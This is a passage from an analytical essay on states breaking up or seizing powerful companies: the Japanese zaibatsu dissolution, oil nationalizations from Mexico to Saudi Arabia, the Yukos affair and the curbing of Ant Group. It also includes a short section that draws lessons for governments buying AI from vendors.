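In Japan a single commander, the American general Douglas MacArthur, gave orders to a Japanese government that stayed in office. In the autumn of 1945 the Yasuda holding company proposed a plan for its own dissolution. The families would surrender their shares and resign from their companies. The other three big zaibatsu accepted the plan, Mitsubishi most reluctantly, and MacArthur's headquarters approved it in November as a first step.

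A Japanese agency, the Holding Company Liquidation Commission, began work in August 1946. It took over the shares owned by eighty-three holding companies and by fifty-six people from ten families, and sold them to the public. Employees had the first right to buy shares in their own company, and nobody could buy more than 1 per cent of a company. By 1949 individuals owned about 70 per cent of the shares on Japan's stock exchanges.

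The zaibatsu families did much worse than Farben's shareholders. The Yasuda plan promised them government bonds that they could not sell for ten years, while inflation was destroying the value of money. A special wealth tax in 1946 also took up to 90 per cent of the largest fortunes.

In January 1947 the occupation extended its purge of wartime leaders to business and removed well over a thousand executives. Unlike the managers of Farben's plants, most of them could not return until the purge ended several years later. Younger managers who had run factories and departments at the same companies replaced them, and they owed their new positions to the families' removal. In July MacArthur's headquarters ordered the Mitsui and Mitsubishi trading companies to dissolve, and each split into more than a hundred firms.

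### The deconcentration law and the reversal of 1948

The sale of shares removed the families but left very large companies, such as Japan Steel and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. The occupation wanted two laws to deal with them, and the Japanese parliament passed both in 1947. The Antimonopoly Law of April banned holding companies and cartels, limited companies' ownership of one another's shares and created a Fair Trade Commission to enforce the rules. The Deconcentration Law of December let the liquidation commission split any company that was large enough to shut out competitors. In February 1948 the commission named 325 companies for review.

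By then the policy had powerful opponents in the United States. James Lee Kauffman, an American lawyer with business clients in Japan, wrote a report criticizing it as close to socialism, and *Newsweek* published his criticisms in December 1947. Senator William Knowland also attacked the policy in Congress. In January 1948 Kenneth Royall, the secretary of the army, said that Japan had to become strong enough to support itself and deter "totalitarian war threats". George Kennan, the State Department's chief planner, also feared that breaking up companies would leave Japan poor and open to communism.

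William Draper, a former investment banker who was now Royall's deputy, did the most to change the policy. He had run economic affairs for the American military government in Germany, where he was Martin's superior. The Sling's *How the "Grandpa of the VC Industry" Sabotaged the Rule of (Antitrust) Law* accuses him of wrecking antitrust enforcement in both Germany and Japan. Draper did oppose breakups, but the charge overstates his influence. Congress was tired of paying for Japan's food and raw materials, and the Cold War gave Washington another reason to want Japanese industry to recover. Draper's banking background may explain why he accepted these arguments so readily.

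MacArthur defended the Deconcentration Law at first, but in May 1948 a review board of five Americans arrived in Tokyo. The board insisted that the commission could no longer split a company for its size alone and needed evidence that the company was restricting competition. In July the occupation decided not to apply the law to banks. The commission then released nearly all of the 325 companies.

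In the end the commission ordered changes at eighteen companies. Some accounts give the number as eleven, because it split only eleven and required the other seven to sell factories or shares. The eleven included Japan Steel, which became two companies, and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, which became three.

### The groups re-form around banks

Many of the new shareholders needed cash and soon sold, and share prices slumped in 1949. Companies without large, loyal shareholders were now easy to buy. In 1952 a speculator acquired a large block of shares in the company that owned Mitsubishi's land in central Tokyo, and the other Mitsubishi companies had to help buy him out.

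In 1953 Japan relaxed the Antimonopoly Law. Banks could own up to 10 per cent of another company, up from 5, and companies could hold shares in competitors if this did not seriously reduce competition. Companies from the old groups bought small stakes in one another and promised, usually informally, not to sell them. They borrowed from their group's bank, to which the Deconcentration Law had never been applied, and their presidents met regularly in clubs. Mitsubishi's trading company re-formed in 1954 and Mitsui's in 1959.

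Hadley argued that these groups were much weaker than the zaibatsu. A family holding company could appoint a subsidiary's directors and give them orders, while a club of presidents could only persuade its members. She also believed that the dissolution had made Japanese industry more competitive, because the groups now entered the same new industries and competed for customers. Japan's postwar growth had many causes, so this is harder to establish than the effect on German chemistry, where Poege could compare one field with another. Her point about control is better supported, since the families never regained control and Japan kept its ban on holding companies until 1997.

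### Why Japan's owners lost more than Germany's

The occupiers had overwhelming force in both countries, but in Germany four armies each held part of IG Farben. Each western power became protective of the plants in its own zone, which made it easier to separate Bayer, Hoechst and BASF but harder to split them further. Japan had one commander and a working government, so the occupation could act quickly against dozens of companies. But under a single command, nobody else had the authority to continue when the US government changed its mind.

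The Cold War affected the two programmes at different stages. By 1948 the liquidation commission already controlled the Japanese families' shares and the purge had removed their managers, so the policy reversal came too late to help either group. The Deconcentration Law had little effect because the main attack on it began when it was only a few weeks old. In Germany the Allies had taken title to Farben in 1945 but had not settled what should replace it, and by the time they made the most important decisions they wanted a strong West German chemical industry.

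Both cases pass the test of lasting twenty years. BASF and Bayer are still separate companies, and Hoechst remained one until a merger in 1999. The political results were more mixed, because breaking up Farben gave its defenders more say in economic policy. The Decartelization Branch had wanted a German government free of business influence, but Müller shows that the work on Farben brought businessmen closer to the government. Bücher's panel drafted its own version of a competition law and, from November 1949, advised Chancellor Konrad Adenauer privately.

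### Whether only total defeat makes this possible

A state can break up its leading companies without losing a war, as courts did in the Standard Oil and Bell cases. The economists John Kwoka and Tommaso Valletti found a substantial number of successful breakups, more of them in regulated industries than in antitrust cases (Northeastern University, *Paper by Kwoka & Valletti on Breaking Up Mergers and Dominant Firms*).

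The closest peacetime parallel to the breakup of the zaibatsu took place in the United States. In the 1920s a few holding companies gained control of much of the country's electricity supply through layers of subsidiaries. In 1935 Congress passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act, which generally limited each holding company to a single connected system. The Supreme Court upheld the breakup provisions in 1946, and most of the large groups had been broken up by the mid-1950s. The Act changed corporate structure in much the same way as the occupation did in Japan, but it took nearly twenty years, and shareholders kept their investments in the separated companies.

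Defeat made a larger difference to the owners. No American court could have taken their property without a hearing, dismissed executives because of the posts they held, or left a family with almost none of its fortune in two or three years. These measures did not always require foreign occupation, however. In January 1945 the French government nationalized the carmaker Renault without compensation because it had worked for the Germans. Its founder, Louis Renault, had died in custody before he could be tried. The new government of liberated France had the support it needed because so many people thought the company had disgraced itself.

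Defeat did not guarantee a breakup either. Although the occupiers controlled the police, the courts and the press, they split only eleven of the 325 Japanese companies and left most of the German targets alone. The companies had no army or vote, and at first they had little access to the people in charge. But the occupiers needed them to produce goods and exports so that American taxpayers would not have to keep feeding both countries. This structural power survived military defeat and influenced the occupiers much as it would have influenced an elected government.

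## Expropriating foreign owners: the nationalization of oil

The Allies could dissolve German and Japanese companies because their armies occupied both countries. By contrast, most of the governments that took over foreign oil companies between 1938 and 1980 were poor and weakly armed, and the owners came from the United States, Britain and other powers that could retaliate. A host government's police could usually reach a company's staff and wells, as Russia's police later could with the Russian company Yukos, but not the owner's tankers, customers or home government.

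### What a concession gave away

Under a concession, a government gave a company the exclusive right to find and sell oil over a large area for decades, in return for a payment. In 1901 the shah of Persia granted the British investor William Knox D'Arcy rights over most of the country for sixty years, in return for £20,000 in cash, £20,000 in shares and 16 per cent of annual profits. The company that grew out of this grant became the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company (now BP), and from 1914 the British government owned just over half of it. According to Rodriguez-Padilla, in *Sovereignty Over Petroleum Resources*, a company with a concession could take all the oil it produced, and in practice it owned the surface and underground rights until the agreement ended.

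Governments had little information about what their oil was worth. The large companies sold most of their crude to their own refineries, so a government owed a share of the profits could not check the amount without seeing the companies' books. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) draws on the historian Katayoun Shafiee's work on the royalty formulas in Iran, which were so technical that they turned disputes over who should control the oil into disputes over how to calculate a payment.

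Host states also had few people who could run an oilfield. In the Persian Gulf in the 1950s, BP employed local people mainly as labourers, Indians as tradesmen, and Europeans and Americans as managers. British companies set up training programmes, but mostly to make workers more productive, not to produce experts who could replace the managers.

Seven large companies, known as the majors, owned most of the tankers, refineries and filling stations that handled internationally traded oil. A government that seized the wells in its territory would therefore have struggled to ship or sell the oil.

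### Why the terms got worse for the companies

Raymond Vernon, an economist at Harvard, explained in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) why such contracts rarely lasted, and called the process the obsolescing bargain. Before drilling, nobody knows whether there is oil, and the government has neither the money nor the skill to find out. The company can invest elsewhere, so it gets generous terms. Once it strikes oil, the risk has gone and the terms look too generous. The company has also sunk its money in wells and pipelines that it can't move, while local staff and officials have begun to learn the business. The government then asks for more, and the company usually agrees because leaving would cost it more.

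Suppose an oil field costs $100 million to develop and then earns $30 million a year, after running costs, for ten years. Before drilling, the company will insist on keeping at least $10 million a year to recover its investment, and much more to make up for dry wells elsewhere. Once it has spent the $100 million, it would rather stay and keep $2 million a year than leave with nothing. The government can then take almost all the profit without losing the company, but it may not attract more investment.

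The Venezuelan government took about 50 per cent of oil profits between 1943 and 1958 and 94 per cent in 1974, the year before it nationalized the industry, according to *Comment to "Oil Production in Latin America"* (2008).

A company can slow this process by keeping something left to deliver. Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez (2022), in *Investing, Producing and Paying Taxes Under Weak Property Rights*, studied all the fields the majors brought into production between 1974 and 1999. In countries with weak property rights, investment, output and tax payments all came later. Delay makes sense when no court will enforce the contract, because a government that seizes the field early loses the investment and taxes still to come.

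### Mexico, 1938

Mexico's 1917 constitution declared that underground oil belonged to the nation, but foreign companies kept producing it. In 1937 the oil workers struck for higher pay, and a labour board awarded them a raise. The companies refused to pay it in full even after the Supreme Court upheld the award, and on 18 March 1938 President Lázaro Cárdenas expropriated them.

The companies refused to carry Mexican oil, threatened to sue anyone who bought it and pressed manufacturers not to supply equipment. Output fell from about 47 million barrels in 1937 to about 39 million in 1938, then rose to about 43 million in 1939. Mexico survived the boycott because its own economy used much of the oil and because Germany and Italy bought some of the rest. President Franklin Roosevelt did not want to drive a neighbour closer to Germany and Italy as war approached.

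Mexico paid one American company, Sinclair, $8.5 million in 1940. A joint commission set the compensation for the other American companies at about $24 million in 1942. The main British company settled in 1947 for about $81 million, or roughly $130 million with interest. The companies had claimed far more, partly because they counted the oil still in the ground, and many historians concluded that they had lost heavily. In *The Empire Struck Back* (2011), the economic historian Noel Maurer argues that they got more than their assets were worth, because they manoeuvred a reluctant Roosevelt into supporting them. He also finds that neither the oil workers' wages nor the government's oil revenue rose after the expropriation.

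### Iran, 1951

The dispute in Iran began over money. *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?* (Mahdavi, 2014) compares the Iranian and Saudi concessions and shows that Iran received 27 per cent of the oil revenue it shared with Britain between 1943 and 1951, while Saudi Arabia received 62 per cent of what it shared with the United States. In December 1950 the American owners of Aramco, the company that held the Saudi concession, agreed to split profits equally with the king. They could afford this because they could deduct the payments from their American taxes, so the US Treasury bore much of the cost.

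Anglo-Iranian offered Iran a smaller increase in 1949. In parliament, the opposition member Hossein Makki complained that the offer was worth seven shillings a ton, while Iraq was negotiating for eighteen and Venezuela received about thirty. Mahdavi later wrote for ISEP, an energy policy institute, that leaders nationalize when they see other producers getting better deals, and Makki's speech fits this well. But money does not explain everything, because by 1949 Iran and Britain already split the revenue in a ratio close to the Saudi one. Iranians also resented their share in earlier years and the company's role in their politics. The prime minister, Ali Razmara, opposed nationalization, and an extremist assassinated him in March 1951. Within two weeks parliament voted to nationalize the industry, and nationalization's leading advocate, Mohammad Mossadegh, soon became prime minister.

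Iran was in a much weaker position than Mexico because it exported nearly all its oil. The British staff left the refinery at Abadan, then the largest in the world. The Royal Navy blocked exports, and Anglo-Iranian sued buyers, claiming it still owned the oil. Meanwhile the majors raised output in Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Iraq, so their customers were barely affected. Iran's output fell from about 660,000 barrels a day in 1950 to about 20,000 in 1952.

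In August 1953 the American and British intelligence services helped Iranian army officers and royalists to overthrow Mossadegh. Historians still argue over how much of the coup was the foreigners' work. In 1954 a consortium took over the oilfields, with Anglo-Iranian holding 40 per cent and American, Dutch and French companies the rest. Iran kept formal title to the oil and received half the profits, a split that might have prevented nationalization, but it did not get control of the industry. Iran owed Anglo-Iranian £25 million in compensation, and the other consortium members paid Anglo-Iranian roughly $600 million for their shares.

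### What changed by 1970

Other oil states did not copy Mexico or Iran for some time. Kobrin (1985), in *Diffusion as an Explanation of Oil Nationalization*, argues that both cases showed the companies could punish a government by cutting it off from world markets. Mexico kept its industry but lost most of its importance as an exporter.

During the 1950s and 1960s the major oil companies lost much of this power. MERIP's *Restructuring the World Energy Industry* (1984) describes how smaller Western firms, some of them state-owned, broke into international production and trade. These "independents" would accept terms that the majors refused, and they gave producing countries other buyers. In 1960 the majors cut the official oil price used to calculate their taxes, without consulting the producing countries. Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela responded by founding the Organization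 of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), where governments could compare their contracts.

Oil-producing states also trained more of their own people. In 1962 Algeria's oil industry had 9 Algerian managers and engineers and 562 foreign ones. By 1971 it had 970 Algerians and 381 foreigners in these jobs, and Algerians held most of the technical posts.

In 1962 the United Nations General Assembly passed Resolution 1803, which recognized that peoples and nations have "permanent sovereignty" over their natural resources. It accepted nationalization for public purposes, with appropriate compensation. The resolution made nationalization look more legitimate and helped governments answer accusations of theft, but it could not help them sell their oil.

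Rising demand did more to help the producing states. Western countries were using much more oil, and American output peaked in 1970, so the United States could no longer make up for a shortage elsewhere. According to Clark, eight states in the Middle East and Africa, including Libya, Iran and Saudi Arabia, produced 39 per cent of the world's oil by 1970. Arab producers had stopped some exports during the 1967 war with Israel, but the companies had found oil elsewhere. When the producers cut supplies again in October 1973, the price rose from about $3 a barrel to $11.65 within months.

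### Libya, Iraq, Venezuela and Saudi Arabia

Libya's new military government, led by Muammar Qaddafi, began in 1970 by pressing the most vulnerable company, Occidental, an American independent that got nearly all its foreign oil from Libya. The government ordered it to cut production, and Exxon would not supply replacement oil cheaply, so Occidental accepted a higher price and a higher tax rate. The other companies soon had to follow. In December 1971 Libya took BP's share of its largest field as a reprisal against Britain. BP threatened to sue buyers, as it had twenty years earlier, but Libya still found customers, including the Soviet Union. According to Kobrin, the North African takeovers of 1971 showed other governments that the companies' sanctions no longer worked.

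Iraq took longer to nationalize its oil. In 1961 it took back more than 99 per cent of the foreign companies' concession area, leaving them only the fields they were already working. It nationalized the main company, the Iraq Petroleum Company, in June 1972, after signing a treaty with the Soviet Union, which was helping it develop a new field. It also divided the owners by offering the French partner continued access to oil. Under a 1973 agreement, the companies received 15 million tons of oil and paid Iraq about £141 million to settle its older claims.

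Venezuela's oil concessions were due to expire in 1983, but the government took over the industry on 1 January 1976 and paid the owners about $1 billion. By then Venezuelans held nearly all the jobs. Exxon's subsidiary continued under a new name with most of the same people, and the former owners signed contracts to supply technical help and buy the oil. Çakır Melek (2014), in *Productivity, Nationalization, and the Role of "News"*, finds significant losses of productivity in countries that nationalized, and a particularly large one in Venezuela. Nationalization may not have caused all of Venezuela's loss, because output there had peaked in 1970, when companies facing higher taxes and the end of their concessions already had little reason to invest.

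Saudi Arabia bought Aramco in stages, taking 25 per cent in 1973, raising its stake to 60 per cent in 1974, and finishing payment for the rest in 1980. It paid for the plant and equipment but not for the oil in the ground. The American companies went on helping to run the business and selling much of its output. In 1984 Ali al-Naimi, who had joined Aramco as a boy in the 1940s, became its first Saudi president. The purchase cost more than a seizure would have, but the state acquired a working company whose former owners wanted it to succeed.

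The majors' share of crude oil fell from 61 per cent in 1970 to 25 per cent in 1979, according to Rodriguez-Padilla, while that of the producing countries' state companies rose from 6 per cent to 55. Most state companies still lacked the money and skill to explore alone. Many governments replaced concessions with production-sharing contracts, under which a foreign company pays for exploration and takes its reward in oil. Rodriguez-Padilla points out that a government could collect the same revenue either way, so the change was mainly political. According to *On the State's Choice of Oil Company*, risk affects whether a state uses its own company or a foreign one, because a state can run a proven field itself more easily than it can gamble public money on an unexplored one.

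### Prices, imitation and weak institutions

Statistical studies have examined why governments nationalized when they did. Kobrin tested whether takeovers in some countries made them more likely in others and found that the data fit this idea. But a wave of takeovers can also arise without imitation, if every government reacts to the same rise in prices.

Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011), in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, ask why a government that wants more money when oil prices rise would nationalize an efficient company instead of raising its taxes. They argue that no outsider can enforce a tax contract against the government that signed it, so the company is safe only while the government values its future efficiency more than what it could seize today. High prices raise the value of seizing the company now, and a ruler whom no parliament or court restrains can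 do so.

In a summary for the economics website VoxEU, Guriev and colleagues describe an early version of their data, covering 73 nationalizations between 1960 and 2002. Takeovers were more likely when the oil price was above its long-run trend and when political institutions were weak. This also held when they compared each country with itself over time. But most of the takeovers happened in the 1970s, and every producer faced the same world price, so the evidence on prices depends heavily on one boom. Takeovers may have become rare in the 1980s partly because there was less left to take. Christensen (2010) warns in *Democracy and Expropriations* that elections and limits on a ruler's power may affect the risk of expropriation in different ways, which a single measure of democracy would hide.

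Mahdavi covered 62 producing countries from 1945 to 2005 and estimated the chance that a country would nationalize in a given year. A very large price shock raised that chance from about 1 per cent to 4 per cent, and joining OPEC raised it from 1 per cent to almost 5. Moving from full autocracy to full democracy cut it from 3 per cent to less than 1. Nationalizations in other countries the previous year also raised the chance, even after he allowed for prices, which supports Kobrin's argument.

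The estimates are better at identifying periods when nationalization was likely than at identifying particular cases. The estimated chance was 10 per cent in 1974 for the United States, which did not nationalize its oil, and close to zero in 1951 for Iran, which did so that year, when oil was cheap and the shah faced a fairly strong parliament. Mahdavi also counted a nationalization whenever a state founded an oil company in which it held a majority. This definition dates Iraq's nationalization to 1964, eight years before it seized the main fields, and includes Canada, which set up Petro-Canada in 1975 but left private companies in business.

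Mahdavi's *Power Grab* (2020) examines what leaders gain personally from nationalization. It argues that nationalization is a gamble, as summarized in UC Santa Barbara's *Rigged States*, because a leader gets money now to buy support but gives up revenue later. It also distinguishes states that only own the oil company from those that also run the fields, as Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable* explains. The latter control how fast they pump, but may pump too much and neglect exploration. Lee's *Petro-friends* (2021) finds instead that leaders survive better when foreigners own the oil. Both may be right if leaders already in danger are the ones who nationalize. A foreign owner's home government may also help protect a leader, as Britain and the United States protected the shah.

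### Lessons for states that buy AI

Yew and colleagues compare how AI companies now sell to governments with how Aramco described itself while Americans still owned it. Aramco called its business a partnership and presented itself as a builder of the Saudi nation. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, markets "sovereign AI", meaning a country's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data and workforce. Other firms sell cloud services and language models under the same label.

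The main lesson of the oil nationalizations is that legal ownership does not end dependence. Oil states still needed foreign experts after nationalization because their own staff had mostly learned to operate particular suppliers' machines, while research and engineering stayed abroad. A country could become dependent in the same way with AI. For example, Nvidia offers a free set of tools for building models, but commercial use requires a licence priced by the number of chips. An engineer trained only on these tools may find it hard to work with another supplier's.

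Yew and colleagues therefore want governments to measure how much skill a contract transfers. Saudi Aramco already scores its suppliers on their training and pay for Saudis and their research in the kingdom. A government buying AI could similarly ask whether its engineers can change and host a model without the vendor. Yew and colleagues also recommend tracing the data people generate when they use AI services, since the supplier may profit from it.

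These are sensible tests for a buyer, but the comparison with oil is a much weaker guide to seizing AI companies, which Yew and colleagues do not propose. As they acknowledge, oil companies came to obtain something that the host country had, whereas AI companies come to sell something that it lacks. A seized well supplied oil for decades, but newer chips will overtake those in a seized data centre within a few years, and the state may not get the model, which can be stored abroad. The supplier can also cut off a customer from a distance, as Microsoft did in 2025 when it ended an Israeli military unit's access to some of its cloud services.

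The obsolescing bargain also depends on the host catching up. Algeria could train most of its oil managers in a decade because the methods for producing oil from a known field changed slowly. AI models improve so quickly that a state whose engineers have learned to run this year's models may still need the company to develop next year's. Vernon expected foreign firms to keep their bargaining power longest in industries where the host always needs the next product.

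## Forcing the owners to submit: Yukos and the Russian oligarchs

A government can coerce a company's owners by arresting, prosecuting or taxing them until they give up the company or stop using it in politics. It does not announce new rules about who may own what, as it would if it nationalized an industry. It uses ordinary criminal and tax law, but only against the owners it chooses, and those who submit can keep their property. Vladimir Putin used this method on Russia's richest businessmen after he became president in 2000.

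### Loans, television and the 1996 election

*The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* (Guriev and Rachinsky, 2005) defines an oligarch as a businessman with enough resources to influence national politics. Some of the best-known oligarchs got their main companies through a scheme called "loans for shares". In 1995 the Russian government was desperate for money, and parliament had banned the sale of state shares in oil companies. The government gave businessmen blocks of shares in twelve large companies to manage, in return for loans of about $800 million (Treisman, 2010, *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*). If it did not repay the loans by September 1996, the lenders could auction the shares and keep 30 per cent of any profit.

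Euromoney's *The communist spectre* reported at the time that nobody in Russia expected the government to repay the loans. The government did not repay them, and most of the lenders sold the shares to themselves at rigged auctions. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, a young banker, got 45 per cent of the oil company Yukos for about $160 million, when the stock market valued that stake at about $290 million.

Treisman agrees that the auctions looked corrupt but disputes that the oligarchs got the companies for almost nothing. Governments elsewhere also sold state companies at a discount, which averaged about 34 per cent. Buyers in Russia ran the extra risk that the Communist candidate, Gennady Zyuganov, would win the June 1996 presidential election and cancel the sales. The largest discounts went to Soviet-era managers who bought shares in the companies they already ran.

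The lenders could sell the shares only after the election, so they had a strong reason to help President Boris Yeltsin win it. Former prime minister Yegor Gaidar thought that Zyuganov might have been unbeatable without the scheme. But Vladimir Gusinsky won nothing in the auctions and still used his television network, NTV, to support Yeltsin's campaign, which suggests that the tycoons would have backed Yeltsin anyway. Yeltsin won, and Vladimir Potanin, the banker who had proposed the scheme, joined the government.

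Treisman calculates that the holdings of another oligarch, Boris Berezovsky, and six other bankers came to at most 15 per cent of national output, although Berezovsky boasted that the seven controlled half the economy. Their power came less from the size of their businesses than from television and from politicians they had helped to elect.

The oligarchs were also unpopular. In a July 2003 poll that Guriev and Rachinsky cite, 88 per cent of Russians said all large fortunes had been made illegally, and 77 per cent wanted the government to reconsider at least some privatizations. A president who attacked an oligarch could therefore count on public support.

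### The bargain of 2000

NTV had criticized the war in Chechnya and mocked Putin in a puppet show. Four days after Putin's inauguration in May 2000, armed police raided the offices of Gusinsky's holding company, Media-Most. In June prosecutors had Gusinsky arrested on a fraud charge and held for three days. In July he agreed to sell Media-Most to Gazprom, the state-controlled gas company, to which it owed money. The press minister signed an annex to the contract that promised an end to the prosecution. Gusinsky went abroad and disowned the deal, but Gazprom used the debts to take over NTV in April 2001. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2004 that the authorities had used Gusinsky's detention to make him sell.

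Berezovsky had helped Putin win power but soon turned against him. ORT, the national channel in which Berezovsky held 49 per cent, attacked Putin's response when the submarine *Kursk* sank in August 2000. Berezovsky left Russia that autumn, while prosecutors were pursuing him over the airline Aeroflot. He sold his stake to a former partner, Roman Abramovich, who did not contest the Kremlin's control of the channel.

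On 28 July 2000 Putin met twenty-one leading businessmen at the Kremlin. Nobody published any terms, but people generally understood that the government would not reopen the privatizations if the owners stayed out of politics. This cannot have meant all politics, because the oligarchs then took over the main business association, met Putin regularly and even drafted laws, as Guriev and Rachinsky describe. They could lobby the Kremlin but could not build a rival power base. Because the bargain was unwritten, Putin could decide when an owner had broken it.

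### What Khodorkovsky did differently

Yukos's market value rose from $235 million at the end of 1999 to almost $33 billion in 2003, making Khodorkovsky the richest man in Russia. The company had become more open about its accounts and hired Western managers. Paul Stephan's *Taxation and Expropriation* calls Yukos's beginnings "sordid" but says that by 2000 the company aspired to be a model of honest business.

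Khodorkovsky gave money to two liberal parties before the parliamentary election of December 2003, and other Yukos shareholders supported the Communists. Yukos's allies in parliament had also helped to block higher oil taxes. At a televised meeting in February 2003, Khodorkovsky complained to Putin about corruption and cited a purchase by the state oil company Rosneft. Putin asked in reply how Yukos had obtained its own reserves. Khodorkovsky denied any ambition for office. According to UPI, he asked how he could get elected when 70 per cent of Russians hated oligarchs more than any other class.

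His business plans also threatened the government's control of oil exports. The state company Transneft owned the main pipelines, so the government could decide who exported oil and by which route. Yukos wanted to build a private pipeline to China and, with other companies, one to the Arctic port of Murmansk. In April 2003 Yukos agreed to merge with Abramovich's oil company, Sibneft, and was discussing selling a large stake to Exxon or Chevron.

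Guriev and Rachinsky explain why an oligarch would want such a sale. Few Russians accepted his ownership of the company as legitimate, so it was safer to sell a large stake to a respected foreign investor, whose home government would object to expropriation. Selling early would bring a low price, but waiting would give the state more time to act. If Exxon had bought into Yukos, Putin would have faced opposition from the US government as well as from Khodorkovsky.

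### From a tax bill to a state company

Police arrested Platon Lebedev, Khodorkovsky's business partner, in July 2003. On 25 October armed officers boarded Khodorkovsky's plane at a Siberian airport and arrested him for fraud and tax evasion. Prosecutors then froze about two-fifths of Yukos's shares, and the merger with Sibneft collapsed.

The attack on the company itself began with its taxes. Yukos had sold its oil cheaply to trading companies in Russian regions with low tax rates, and these companies resold it at the market price. Most of the profit was therefore taxed at the low rates, though the trading companies had hardly any staff or business of their own. In April 2004 the tax ministry treated their income as Yukos's and billed Yukos 99 billion roubles, about $3.4 billion, for the year 2000. Later bills added value-added tax on exported oil, which would normally have been exempt,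 and doubled some penalties on the ground that Yukos was a repeat offender. The claims for 2000 to 2004 came to about $24 billion.

The courts had frozen Yukos's assets, so it could not sell them to pay its tax bill. It offered the bailiffs its shares in Sibneft, but they chose to sell Yuganskneftegaz, the subsidiary that produced about 60 per cent of its oil. At the auction on 19 December 2004, the only bid was $9.4 billion from Baikalfinansgrup, an unknown company created two weeks earlier. Rosneft bought Baikalfinansgrup within days. The Moscow Times' *British Court Allows Yukos Shareholders to Pursue Russian Assets in $65Bln Dispute* (2026) puts the discount to market value at more than 60 per cent, though the valuation the government had commissioned from a Western bank implies a smaller one.

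Khodorkovsky received a nine-year sentence in 2005, later cut to eight, and a second conviction in 2010. He stayed in prison until Putin pardoned him in December 2013. A Moscow court declared Yukos bankrupt in August 2006, Rosneft bought most of what was left, and the authorities struck Yukos off the register in November 2007. Rosneft could run the oilfields because it kept the engineers and workers along with the wells.

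### What the courts found

The European Court of Human Rights ruled on Yukos's complaint in September 2011. It accepted that the trading companies were shams and that Russia could tax Yukos on their profits. But it found that Russia had given Yukos too little time to prepare for the first tax case, imposed some penalties retroactively, collected the debt too fast and charged excessive fees. The court found insufficient proof that Russia had used the proceedings to destroy the company. In 2014 it awarded the shareholders about €1.9 billion, but Russia's Constitutional Court later ruled that Russia did not have to pay.

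In July 2014 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague reached a much harsher verdict on Russia. Three companies that had owned most of Yukos brought the claim under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy. They counted as foreign because they were registered in Cyprus and the Isle of Man, though Russians were behind them. The arbitrators concluded that Russia's main aim had been to bankrupt Yukos and take its assets. They put the loss at almost $67 billion but cut the award by a quarter, to about $50 billion, because Yukos had abused the low-tax regions.

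The two rulings differ partly because the judges and the arbitrators answered different questions. The European Court required strong proof of a hidden motive and awarded shareholders compensation only for unlawful penalties and fees. The arbitrators considered Russia's measures against Yukos together and awarded the owners compensation for losing the company. Neither the court nor the arbitrators accepted Yukos's claim that its tax arrangements had been proper.

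### Collecting the award

Russia argued that it had never agreed to arbitration because it had signed the Energy Charter Treaty but never ratified it. A Dutch court set the awards aside in April 2016, and an appeal court reinstated them in February 2020, according to the UK Supreme Court. In 2021 the Dutch Supreme Court sent one remaining issue to judges in Amsterdam, who also ruled against Russia. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last appeal on 17 October 2025. By then Russia owed more than $65 billion with interest, according to OSW's *Final verdict in the 'Yukos case'* (2025).

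The former shareholders still have to find Russian property that a court will let them seize. In England, Russia claimed state immunity and lost, then argued that the men behind the shareholders had acquired Yukos by bribery. In March 2026 Mr Justice Bright held that this would be no defence even if true. WilmerHale's *Investor State Award Enforced Despite Bribery Allegation* (2026) explains that this was because the allegation was a matter for the arbitrators. According to Mondaq's *Latest Development In The USD 50 Billion Yukos Saga*, he wrote that such litigation "is not a moral beauty contest". But he refused to enforce the award of about $50 million in legal costs.

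Russia has appealed. In October 2026 the Court of Appeal ordered it to deposit nearly £1 million, citing a "real risk" that it would not pay if it lost (Simson 2026, *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit*). In the United States, a federal court paused the shareholders' suit in November while a higher court decides the same issue in another case (Dreid 2026, *DC Judge Pauses Decade-Old $50B Yukos-Russia Award Suit*).

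Russia has lost nearly every important ruling since 2020 but still has the oilfields, and as of March 2026 the shareholders had recovered only about $1.9 million, mostly from the sale of vodka trademarks. The Russian central bank's reserves, which Western governments froze in 2022, would cover the whole debt, but central banks have special legal protection, and OSW points out that the freeze was a political decision, not a court order.

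### Ant Group: submission without destruction

China made its best-known businessman submit without taking his company away. Jack Ma had founded the online retailer Alibaba and controlled Ant Group, whose payment app Alipay had about a billion users. Ant also arranged consumer loans worth about 1.7 trillion yuan (roughly $250 billion), for which banks supplied nearly all the money and took most of the risk. In a speech on 24 October 2020, Ma accused Chinese banks of thinking like pawnshops and criticized financial regulators. Regulators summoned him on 2 November and published draft rules that would make online lenders fund at least 30 per cent of each loan they made jointly with a bank. The next day the Shanghai stock exchange halted Ant's share sale, which would have raised more than $34 billion and been the largest in history.

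In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for stopping merchants from selling on rival sites. Ant had to reorganize under the central bank's supervision and put more capital behind its loans. In January 2023 Ma gave up control of the company, cutting his share of the votes from more than half to about 6 per cent. Ant paid a fine of about $1 billion that July and has remained in business.

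The lending rules had a sound purpose, because Ant earned fees on loans while the banks would bear most of the losses if the loans failed. Regulators had worried about this before Ma spoke. But they had also approved the share sale, so the timing suggests that they, or the leaders above them, were punishing him for the speech. The Chinese state didn't need a company like Rosneft to take over the business, because Ant's own staff kept running it under new rules.

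### Reassertion or a ruler's seizure?

The best argument that Putin was recovering public power is that the oligarchs had acquired some of it. They had helped to choose a president, blocked taxes and planned their own export routes. In *State-led coercive takeovers in Putin's Russia*, Yorke argues that officials initiated the Yukos affair and similar takeovers because they wanted economic development and were responding to what they saw as threats to the state's sovereignty, not because they were greedy. Two of the other companies taken over went to new private owners, so expanding state ownership was not always the aim.

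Substantial evidence also suggests that the ruling group seized Yukos for itself. Igor Sechin, one of Putin's closest aides, became chairman of Rosneft in July 2004, five months before it acquired Yuganskneftegaz. The buyer at the Yuganskneftegaz auction hid its backers. Sibneft had used similar tax arrangements, but its main owner, Abramovich, was on good terms with the Kremlin and sold the company to Gazprom for $13 billion in 2005. Putin's economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, called the auction the swindle of the year.

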